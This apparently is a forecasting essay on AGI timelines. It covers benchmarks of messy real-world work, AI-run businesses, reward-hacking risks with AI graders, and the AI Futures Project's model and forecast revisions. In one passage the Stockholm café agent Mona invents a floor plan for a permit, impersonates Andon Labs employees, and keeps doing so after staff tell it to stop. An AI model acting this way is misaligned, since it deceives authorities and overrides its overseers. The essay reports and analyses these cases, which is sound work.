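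Sometimes nobody can judge success even afterwards. Wiblin gives the example of a chief executive, who may never learn whether a different strategy would have worked better. Executives must also choose what to pay attention to, and a training task with a written goal leaves out that choice. An agent might write an excellent marketing plan for a shop whose real problem is its lease, and a grader who saw only the plan would give it full marks.

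### Assignments with a clear brief

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on individual computer-based tasks from 44 occupations, including real estate and financial advice. People with at least 14 years' experience designed the tasks, and graders compare each model's answer with a professional's. When OpenAI published the benchmark in September 2025, the best models won about 40% of the comparisons. By July 2026, graders preferred the professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's in less than 5% of comparisons.

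People graded the first set of answers and AI graded the second, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. AI graders may overrate AI work, but less than a year earlier they still rated the human answers higher, so Wiblin is confident that the models have improved a lot. GDPval's more serious flaw is that someone has already defined each task and supplied what is needed to do it.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on larger assignments, using 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each on average. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The score is the share of projects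 on which the agent's work is at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects, when the index launched in 2025. The Decoder reports that in the July 2026 update, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 16.1%, or about 39 projects. These results predate the models released in the autumn, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

On METR's scale, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 40% of 25-hour software tasks, assuming its success rate fell with task length as GPT-5's did. Fable 5's 16% on the freelance projects is well below that, which fits the view that agents are weaker outside software. But the comparison is rough, because the projects vary in length and matching a professional is a higher bar than passing automatic tests. Many projects also need 3D models, video or audio, so some failures may come from trouble with those formats rather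 than poor judgment.

The score also gives no credit for a project that is nearly good enough, even if a freelancer could finish it in an hour, so it understates how useful agents are. But it overstates how well they could do whole jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed GDPval, the RLI and a third test, and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate a profession from end to end. The RLI, for example, leaves out finding clients and agreeing on what they want, which freelancers also have to do.

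### Simulated businesses and office projects

Vending-Bench 2 gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a simulated year. The agent must deal with difficulties including dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs. Models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 by July 2026. Andon Labs, the start-up that created the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

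That human figure was calculated, not measured by having people play the game. The best strategy is also rather odd, according to Wiblin, because the player has to persuade suppliers to hand over stock for almost nothing and then sell only items with very high margins, such as family-sized bags of crisps. Some recent models have scored lower because their developers trained them to behave more ethically, so a lower score may not mean that a model is worse at management.

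The most informative result is that the models don't work out how to maximise profit, as a sensible human player would, even though they can do arithmetic far harder than anything in the game. They seem to have the skill but not to use it unless asked.

AA-Briefcase, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026, tests agents on office work. Its 91 tasks belong to four projects, each spread over several weeks, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. The agent has to find what it needs in thousands of files, including emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts, and then produce a spreadsheet, presentation or memo. At launch, Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

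On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led by early December 2026 with a rating of 1811, ahead of Opus 5.5 on 1796 and Fable 5.2 on 1781. The top fifteen entries all came out after the June launch. Claude Opus 5, released in July, was fifteenth on 1653. If the ratings work as they do in chess, Sonnet 5.5 would beat Opus 5 about 71% of the time.

These ratings combine the share of criteria met with comparisons against other models' work. They include no human professional, so they don't measure how close the models are to people. The test also has less continuity than its length suggests, because the agent does each task in a separate run without its own earlier work. A bad recommendation in week one therefore doesn't affect the agent's tasks in week four.

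### Agents in charge of real projects

The AI Village gives AI models real goals, such as organising an event, and lets them work together or alone. By July 2026 the models had raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise and attracted 98 newsletter subscribers. They had also brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park and recruited 39 participants for an experiment. Earlier models forgot what they were doing and needed human help to continue. Later ones forgot less often but spent too much time planning. The record shows that the models improved, but not by how much, because the organisers kept changing the models, goals and software and had no human team doing the same projects.

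Andon Labs has put agents in charge of real businesses, starting with vending machines. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it judged the agents "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves. They handled small tasks well but planned poorly and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly.

In April 2026 the company opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. A lead agent acts as chief executive, and other agents under it handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics (Fortune, 2026). People do the physical work.

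Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, manages the shop. It started with $100,000 and a three-year lease. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. By September about $60,000 was left, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to a visiting journalist quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The balance had dropped by about $30,000 in the first three months and only about $4,000 in the next two. Better management could explain the slower decline, but the reports may have counted different costs.

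Luna can handle some of the routine work, such as hiring staff, talking to suppliers and tracking deliveries. A clerk called it a "decent manager" who was flexible about time off, but he ignores some of its instructions and said it was "almost like I'm running the store". Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. In August it recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

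The agent in Stockholm is called Mona and runs on Google's Gemini. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for baristas and got a permit for outdoor seating by submitting an invented floor plan. It also posed as an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol licence, and tried again under another employee's name after staff told it to stop. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them. An Andon Labs employee quoted in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) blames the agent's limited context window. Once an old order drops out of the window, Mona loses track of it. This is a practical example of the continual-learning problem, which written notes have not solved in this case.

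The café took in $5,700 in less than four weeks after opening, or more than $200 a day. By 12 November it was still making a loss. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days Mona cost at least as much to run as the café made in sales. Ten purchases a day would have to average more than $20 each to match the opening weeks, so sales have almost certainly fallen.

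The losses are weaker evidence of bad management than they look. Wiblin points out that most new cafés run by people also close within a few years. If 60% of them do, a café with a hopeless manager is at most 1.7 times as likely to close as an ordinary one. There is also no nearby shop with a human manager and the same budget to compare against. The San Francisco experiment makes customers buy through Luna by telephone even when a clerk is present, which probably reduces sales.

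A profit would be much stronger evidence, because a hopeless manager would rarely make one. Until an agent makes one, we can learn more from its specific mistakes than from its accounts, because an ordinary manager may also lose money on a café but would not forget what is in the storeroom.

### Does training on checkable work improve judgment?

AI companies can keep scaling up reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. If this training also makes models better at setting priorities and judging people, an effect Wiblin calls spillover, scaling may be enough to produce an agent that can do whole jobs. If it doesn't, AI could be superhuman at programming but mediocre at management for years. The companies may have measured spillover, but Wiblin had seen no published results by July 2026.

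The broadest evidence for spillover comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), in which experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. Mertens and colleagues concluded that AI mostly improves gradually across many kinds of work at once. They found little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks, which one might expect if training helped only with the skills it targeted.

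But broad progress has other possible causes. Companies may be training directly on many kinds of office work, and better pretraining improves almost everything. Fable 5's lead on the RLI, for example, may come from its size rather than from practice on code. That would still support the view that scaling is enough, but it wouldn't show that training on tasks with checkable results improves performance on other tasks. The tasks were also limited to those a language model can do in text, which leaves out much of what a manager does.

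Patel argues that uneven spillover can still matter. He considers GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, but says it does "basically everything way better than GPT-3". Another advance of that size could make even a model's weakest skills good enough for most jobs.

The same families of models can be very good at one kind of work and poor at the other, which is evidence against strong spillover. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, yet Luna does almost no long-term planning for the shop. In METR's November 2026 results, models were also weaker on tasks that call for judgment. Pandey reports that the shop experiment shows that agents struggle to act without direct prompts. This fits the Vending-Bench results and suggests that spillover may improve an agent's skills faster than its ability to judge when to use them.

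A company could test this by taking two copies of one model, giving one of them extra reinforcement learning on code and mathematics alone, and comparing the two on messy work. Any improvement in that copy's messy work would have to come from spillover.

### Could AI graders fill the gap?

Developers may not need much spillover if they can score open-ended work. One way is to have experts write a list of criteria once for each task, which an AI grader can then use to score thousands of attempts. AI grading of GDPval and the criteria in AA-Briefcase suggest that a lot of professional work can be scored this way.

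Training amplifies an AI grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader passes 90% of good business plans and 5% of bad ones. If half of a model's plans are good, about 95% of those that pass are good. If only 2% are good, that share falls to about 27%, and training mostly rewards bad plans that look convincing. AI graders are therefore much better at improving a skill the model nearly has than at teaching it a new one. A program that checks proofs doesn't have this problem, because it passes no invalid ones.

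A list of criteria can also miss something important. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's test of legal work, an answer could meet every criterion and still contain an invented fact. The latest version gives such answers no credit. But a model in training makes far more attempts than experts can read, and some of those attempts will exploit gaps that nobody has noticed.

Even a perfect reader can't tell from a plan alone whether it will work, because that depends on customers who haven't seen it yet. A simulator could produce a year of results in a few hours, but the agent would then learn how simulated customers behave rather than real ones. For example, an agent can do very well on Vending-Bench 2 by persuading simulated suppliers to give away their stock, which is unlikely to work on a real wholesaler.

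### Why nobody knows whether the gap is closing

Agents are improving at both clean and messy work, so forecasters need to know whether performance on messy work is catching up or falling further behind. Existing tests can support either answer. The table compares three of them over periods of about a year or less. The Vending-Bench figures are the final balance as a share of the estimated $63,000.

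| Test | Earlier result | July 2026 | Gain in percentage points | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, share of comparisons won | 40% | About 95% | 55 | 2.4 |
| Remote Labor Index, share of projects | 2.5% | 16.1% | 14 | 6.4 |
| Vending-Bench 2, share of human estimate | 1.6% | 16% | 14 | 10 |

Models improved most in percentage points on GDPval, which has the clearest tasks. Measured by growth factor, they improved least on GDPval and most on running a simulated business. Neither comparison is fair. A score of 40% can't rise tenfold, but a score near zero can, even while the agent still fails at almost everything. GDPval scores also have little room left to rise, so performance on the messier tests will probably seem to catch up whatever happens to the underlying abilities.

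A fair measurement would put well-defined tasks and messy work on one scale. Researchers could prepare two versions of each project: a clean one with a full specification and a test for success, and a messy one with only a client's vague request, old emails and more problems than anyone has time to solve. Skilled people would do both versions, which would give a time horizon for each. The software around the models would have to stay the same from year to year, and human judges would have to score the results without knowing who produced them.

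Suppose such a study found a horizon of 16 hours on clean projects and one hour on messy ones. If the clean horizon doubled every four months, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in 28 months. The messy horizon would take 44 months at the same rate, but more than seven years if it doubled every eight months. The difference between the two growth rates, which no existing test measures, matters more than the size of today's gap.

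Experiments like Andon's could help if there were many more of them. In September 2026 the company opened a waiting list for Pion, the system it uses to run its businesses, so that other owners can hand theirs to agents. But owners who volunteer will probably choose businesses they expect an agent to run well. Each business would also need a similar one with a human manager for comparison.

### What agents can do and what firms use them for

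Adoption, meaning how widely people and firms use AI, can run ahead of capability or lag behind it. Andon Labs put the AI agent Luna in charge of a shop, but Luna couldn't run it profitably. A firm may also leave a capable agent unused because of legal liability, old software or customers who want to deal with a person.

Adoption figures are a poor guide to whether AI can do whole jobs. Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails counts as a user whether or not the chatbot could do their job. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* reports that companies attributed more than 100,000 US job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, less than 0.1% of American jobs. Some of those companies may have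 cut staff because they expected AI to improve, or blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Other companies may have replaced people with AI without saying so.

Most of the AGI definitions used in these forecasts don't require adoption. The survey by Grace and colleagues and the Metaculus question cover only what machines can do. The Automated Coder milestone requires an agent that is valuable to one AI company, but no wider use. LEAP's definition requires a product to be on sale, but firms don't have to buy it. However, LEAP's date depends on when panelists agree that AGI exists, and some may want to see agents doing real jobs first.

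Ege Erdil's forecast of "full automation" by 2040 is harder to classify. If he means that AI will actually be doing the work, his date includes the time firms need to reorganise, and part of his disagreement with Kokotajlo is about how quickly companies will do that rather than about AI. Forecasts of a jump in economic growth also depend on adoption.

Slow adoption could also slow the development of more capable agents. Developers have few records of how people handle a difficult supplier or decide which problem to tackle first. Agents working in ordinary firms would produce records of this kind of work, including how their decisions turned out. If firms don't try agents until they can manage a whole job, developers will have to get that data elsewhere.

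## How do the three answers turn into a date?

A forecaster who has answered all three questions still has to combine the answers into a date. That date depends heavily on the chance that automated research takes off, meaning that it speeds up AI progress enough to bring AGI within a few years. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between the start of 2027 and the start of 2031 if there is a takeoff, and at any time between the start of 2032 and the start of 2062 if there isn't.

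| Chance of a takeoff | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|
| 80% | Mid-2029 |
| 60% | Spring 2030 |
| 40% | Start of 2037 |
| 20% | Spring 2043 |

If the four early years together have a 60% chance of AGI, each year has a 15% chance, and the total reaches 50% in the spring of 2030. If they have only a 40% chance, the other 60 percentage points are spread over the next 30 years at two points a year, so the total reaches 50% five years after the early period ends.

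Forecasters at 60% and 40% hold rather similar views, but their medians are almost seven years apart. Their probabilities of AGI before 2031 differ by only 20 points, so comparing those is fairer.

The two forecasters should also care about different evidence. Suppose new data on chips and power showed that AGI would arrive by 2047 at the latest, even without a takeoff. The forecaster at 20% would move their median from 2043 to 2037, while the forecaster at 60% would not change theirs.

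### What Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil differed in much this way in November 2026, when Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50% and Erdil put it at 10 to 20%. Erdil told Patel that they differ mainly in how far they believe in a "software-only singularity". This would be a self-sustaining loop that needs no extra chips and little new real-world data, and fits perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil doesn't rule it out but thinks the evidence is too weak to make it likely.

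Kokotajlo's forecast has two steps. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot. If he gave the first step a 75% chance of happening before 2029 and the second a 70% chance of following quickly, the chance of both would be about 53%. Someone who accepted the 75% but gave the second step only 25% would get about 19%, which is close to Erdil's figure. Kokotajlo and Erdil could therefore agree about when AI will take over AI research and disagree only about what happens next.

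Few published forecasts separate these steps. METR (2025) did so in its pilot survey, asking eight experts and ten superforecasters to assume that AI matches top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027, and then to estimate the chance that progress becomes more than three times as fast.

Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation needs no dramatic assumptions about the 2030s. If he gives 20% to the years before 2029, he needs another 30 points to reach 50% by 2040, or about a 4% chance in each year that begins without full automation. With the same yearly chance, raising the 20% to 40% would move his median to 2033, and lowering it to zero would move it to 2045. These figures assume that an intelligence explosion would bring full automation almost at once, which is generous if full automation includes physical work.

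The two agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both say the gap between their probabilities isn't huge, and that even Erdil's figure is high enough for society to need a realistic plan. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary. They disagree about whether to pause development now, which Erdil considers too early, and about how well very powerful AIs would treat people.

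Erdil also expects capable agents by the end of 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and AI that can control robots to fold laundry at about human speed. His late median comes mainly from doubts about the feedback loop, so impressive new agents alone may not change it much.

Paul Christiano's forecast of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is harder to convert into a median date. If he expected the same chance in every later year, his median would be the summer of 2028. If one in three were his total chance of an early takeoff, and he spread the remaining two-thirds evenly over 2032 to 2062, his median would be mid-2039.

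### How the AI Futures Model works

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Model, a simulation that the AI Futures Project uses to calculate its dates. The simulation follows the leading AI company over time. People, AI and experiments produce better algorithms, which combine with growing training compute to raise effective compute. Higher effective compute makes AI better at coding and research judgment, which speeds up the next round of work. The authors run the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The probability of reaching a milestone by a given date is the share of runs that reach it by then. Data support some of the values, and the authors call the rest "intuitive guesses".

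Each simulated history has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, and the stage ends with the Automated Coder. In the second, AI improves at research judgment until it matches the best human researcher and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. The length of this stage depends on how good the AI's judgment already is when it takes over coding, how quickly that judgment improves, and how much a shortage of compute for experiments slows research. In the last stage, AI does all the research and may set off an intelligence explosion.

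The model does not assume an explosion. With the values Eli Lifland, one of its authors, chose in December 2025, better research judgment alone does not cause an explosion in the median case, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the runs, each doubling takes less time than the last. Some runs go from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months, and in others the acceleration fades until the company gets more chips. Like the simple example above, the model therefore produces a fast group of outcomes and a slow one.

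Its weakest part is the conversion from AI research ability to general ability, which the authors say is very rough. They also assume that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland thought modelling data properly would probably make his dates somewhat later.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The model's later dates all depend on when AI takes over coding. The original version estimated this by extending the trend in METR's time horizon until agents could complete tasks long enough for them to replace a company's programmers. Nobody knows how long those tasks would have to be. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that any finite length would necessarily be enough.

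The shape of the trend matters even more. In December 2025, the model's date for the Automated Coder was 2029 with Kokotajlo's values, which included faster-than-exponential growth in the time horizon. When he switched to plain exponential growth and changed nothing else, the date moved to 2034. Plain exponential growth with the faster four-month doubling time seen in recent AI models gave 2030.

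In August 2026 the team added two other methods, one of which uses revenue. Revenue at the leading AI company had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the team extends this relationship and guesses how much a company would earn when it had just automated coding. If revenue grows five- to sevenfold a year, a guess that is wrong by a factor of ten shifts the date by only 14 to 17 months. A bigger problem is that revenue can rise for reasons other than capability, such as a company using more of its chips to serve customers.

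The team prefers the third method, which extrapolates coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That is log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, which take about 21 months and give a date of May 2028. The table shows how the date changes with other values.

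| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 months | February 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

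The uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range that Kokotajlo took from METR's later trial, which METR thinks understates the benefit. The uplift of 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey in April. Although these are very different estimates of how much AI helps with programming today, the resulting dates for the Automated Coder are only 20 months apart. Changing the doubling time from five months to ten has a slightly larger effect, delaying the Automated Coder by 21 months.

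The doubling time is also the hardest value to check. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The team lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview arrived ahead of the usual trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Lifland and colleagues point out that a constant exaggeration in the surveys would not by itself create a rising trend. But they have no series of controlled trials to show whether staff exaggerated more as the tools became more impressive.

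With Kokotajlo's values, all three methods gave similar dates, which the team found "somewhat encouraging". The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose the values for all three methods and the methods share assumptions about growth in compute and algorithms. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admits it may have unconsciously leaned towards its existing views.

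In August, the three authors also made quite different forecasts for the Automated Coder using the same model, after each had adjusted the model's output by hand.

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

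Kokotajlo and Lifland nearly agree about the earliest plausible date, and their medians are about two years apart. Their latest plausible dates differ by 40 years. Lifland assigns a much higher probability to the trends breaking or the model having missed something.

### How the team's forecasts moved

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. Its authors have since moved their dates later, then earlier again. They also changed the milestone they reported, so only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable.

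| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
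| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The team's forecasts moved later in 2025 more because it corrected its modelling than because AI progress was disappointing. With Lifland's values, the December model moved the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from expecting less help from AI before it could do all the coding. The old model had not properly accounted for ideas getting harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated the help from early systems. Revised estimates of other values, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments each added about a year.

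In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier by about a year and a half. METR's new task set showed a faster trend, and new models had stayed on it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

In an extrapolation from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, those two changes would move the date about two years earlier, from November 2031, when the horizon would reach three working years, to October 2029, when it would reach one. Kokotajlo's actual medians were earlier still, because the full model also includes help from AI and faster-than-exponential growth.

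The August update added the uplift and revenue methods and moved the dates somewhat earlier. The largest change came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In August, Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder was January 2030. Less than three months later, he expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

### What the November update can support

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had risen 1.9-fold, with about 80% of the increase due to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

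The team's response was to keep only the simulated histories that matched METR's figure. In half of those, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by February 2027. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates became later. Several simpler methods gave later dates too:

- A straight-line extrapolation of improvement in research judgment gave July or September 2027.
- A projection of the share of research that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027.
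- An exponential extrapolation of the uplift reported by staff gave mid-2028.

The February date deserves little weight. The matching histories were a small minority of those the model produced, and they are a reliable guide to later progress only if they sped up for the same reason Anthropic did. A search for the cause of the model's error reached no strong conclusion. The simpler methods avoid this problem, but most of them use data about Anthropic from the same few months, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. METR also said it would not be surprised if progress were only 1.3 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, the speed-up from AI is just 1.24 times.

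Tadepalli doubts that AI's share is so large. METR did not rule out faster growth in experimental compute as a cause. He calculates that if Anthropic had twice as much experimental compute as its earlier trend implied, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. He thinks such an increase is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

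He also cites an OpenAI survey in which the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. From this he calculates that the latest AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast, far below the figures from Anthropic's polls. The comparison understates the total benefit, since GPT-5.2 already helped researchers, and OpenAI's experience may differ from Anthropic's. But the survey is still a good reason not to base a date on Anthropic's polls alone.

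Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that the first step of Kokotajlo's forecast, full automation of AI research, will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that the second, an intelligence explosion, will follow. AI turned out to supply much more research labour than he had expected for its level of capability. But a twofold speed-up doesn't test whether a shortage of compute would stop progress at several times today's pace. Davidson is therefore less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures team seems to be, though he expects automated research to make progress much faster either way.

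### Forecast changes that the press misread

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his prediction from 2027. He had never predicted 2027 with confidence, and it was not his median when the scenario was published. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. His median then moved later, and shifting the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

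Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said at publication that Kokotajlo's median was 2028, though he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year, and that the other authors had later medians. It suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. The newspapers compared 2027 with his new median, but his median had moved from 2028 to December 2030. Some articles also mistook the default date on the model's website, which came from Lifland's values, for Kokotajlo's view.

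A different mistake appeared in November, in the summary of 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The summary says that the team moved its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher five months earlier. The article itself correctly explains that, if METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo's forecast moved by about a year or more, from a 50% chance before 2029 to a likely arrival in 2027.

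### Why the answers depend on one another

Each of the three answers affects the others, so they can't be estimated separately and multiplied. Agents that can handle longer and less tidy tasks can do more AI research, so evidence that agents are improving also makes a takeoff more likely. A takeoff would also produce better agents. *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* makes the same point about a slightly different list of questions. It argues that continued growth in hardware and algorithms makes a software feedback loop more plausible, and that such a loop would make a jump in agents' usefulness more likely.

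This dependence can move the median date by more than a decade, even between forecasters who give the same probability for each question. Suppose an early AGI requires a favourable answer to all three questions, and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance. If the answers were independent, the chance that all three were favourable would be 12.5%. If they always came out the same way, it would be 50%. In the example at the start of this section, 12.5% puts the median in late 2044 and 50% puts it in 2031.

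Early AGI may not require a favourable answer to all three, because automated research might find whatever current methods lack. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought the most plausible gaps were continual learning and learning from few examples. He argued that companies might automate AI research without closing these gaps, because many deployed agents could pool their experience, large collections of files could serve as memory, and developers could update the model often. Much faster research would then supply the missing methods. In his conversation with Erdil, he said that limits such as the need for so much data would "melt away relatively quickly".

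Patel still believes weak learning abilities limit what models can do at work, but he now thinks AI could automate AI research first.

Under this argument, current methods have to achieve much less. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they are enough for AGI by themselves, and a 60% chance, including that 20%, that they are enough to automate AI research. If automated researchers had a 50% chance of finding what was missing when current methods could automate research but not reach AGI, the total chance of AGI without another human breakthrough would be 40% (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5), twice as high as from scaling alone. The weak point is the 50% chance, because nobody has yet seen automated research discover a new way of learning.

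### Which answers make the others unimportant

If automated research takes off and its gains spread to other kinds of work, the limits of today's methods hardly affect the date. They matter only if they prevent AI from doing AI research. Growth in chip production after 2031 also matters little, because AGI would probably have arrived by then.

If scaling alone produces AGI by 2030, the feedback loop can bring the date forward by at most a few years. If agents never become good enough to run AI research, the loop's potential strength doesn't affect the date, which then depends on how fast compute grows and how soon people find better methods.

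The loop could also work without bringing AGI soon if Tadepalli is right that a lack of data from outside AI research may hold back the next step. Suppose it takes ten years to collect enough records of how managers, negotiators and therapists do their jobs. A Superhuman AI Researcher at the end of 2027 would then lead to AGI in 2037, however quickly it improved its own code. If it found a way to learn the same skills from a tenth of the data, the wait could fall to one year.

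Christiano told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would struggle to compete with or control. Such a system could become dangerous without being able to do every job. The need for outside data could therefore delay LEAP's version of AGI by years without delaying the risks that concern him.

Forecasters can also give different dates from the same test scores because they disagree about how AI research is linked to other work. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected machines to match humans before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But someone can expect a long wait without expecting slow progress on benchmarks if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of how well AI can do real jobs. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI start-up with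 longer timelines. A forecaster who doubts the benchmarks in this way has little reason to choose an earlier date when a model gets a higher score, but would have good reason to do so if an agent began to run a shop well.

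## Whose forecasts have been right so far?

People who forecast when AGI will arrive have also predicted test scores, company revenue and mathematical discoveries. Many of those predictions can already be checked, unlike a forecast of AGI in 2050. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of them with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had expected progress slightly too soon, and Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they expected in six months arrived in six to 18.

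The original surveys confirm that most forecasters were too slow, but they only partly support this ranking.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best model to score 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The best score reached 94% by September 2026. *Introducing LEAP* reports that only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public had expected AI to master the test by the end of 2030.

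Another forecast failed within weeks. In late 2025, the median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted that the top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump was smaller than it sounds, because the hard section had only 15 problems. A commenter pointed out that GPT-5.2 solved five of them and that earlier models had solved three between them, though no more than one each. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps from a different set of problems. Both scores are far above the 14% forecast for 2026.

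Superforecasters predicted the fastest growth in METR's 80% time horizon. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about it in April and May 2026, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year, the median expert 3.4 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's forecast but not the other two, with almost eight months of the year left. The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months, which matched the long-run trend but was slower than the recent one. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

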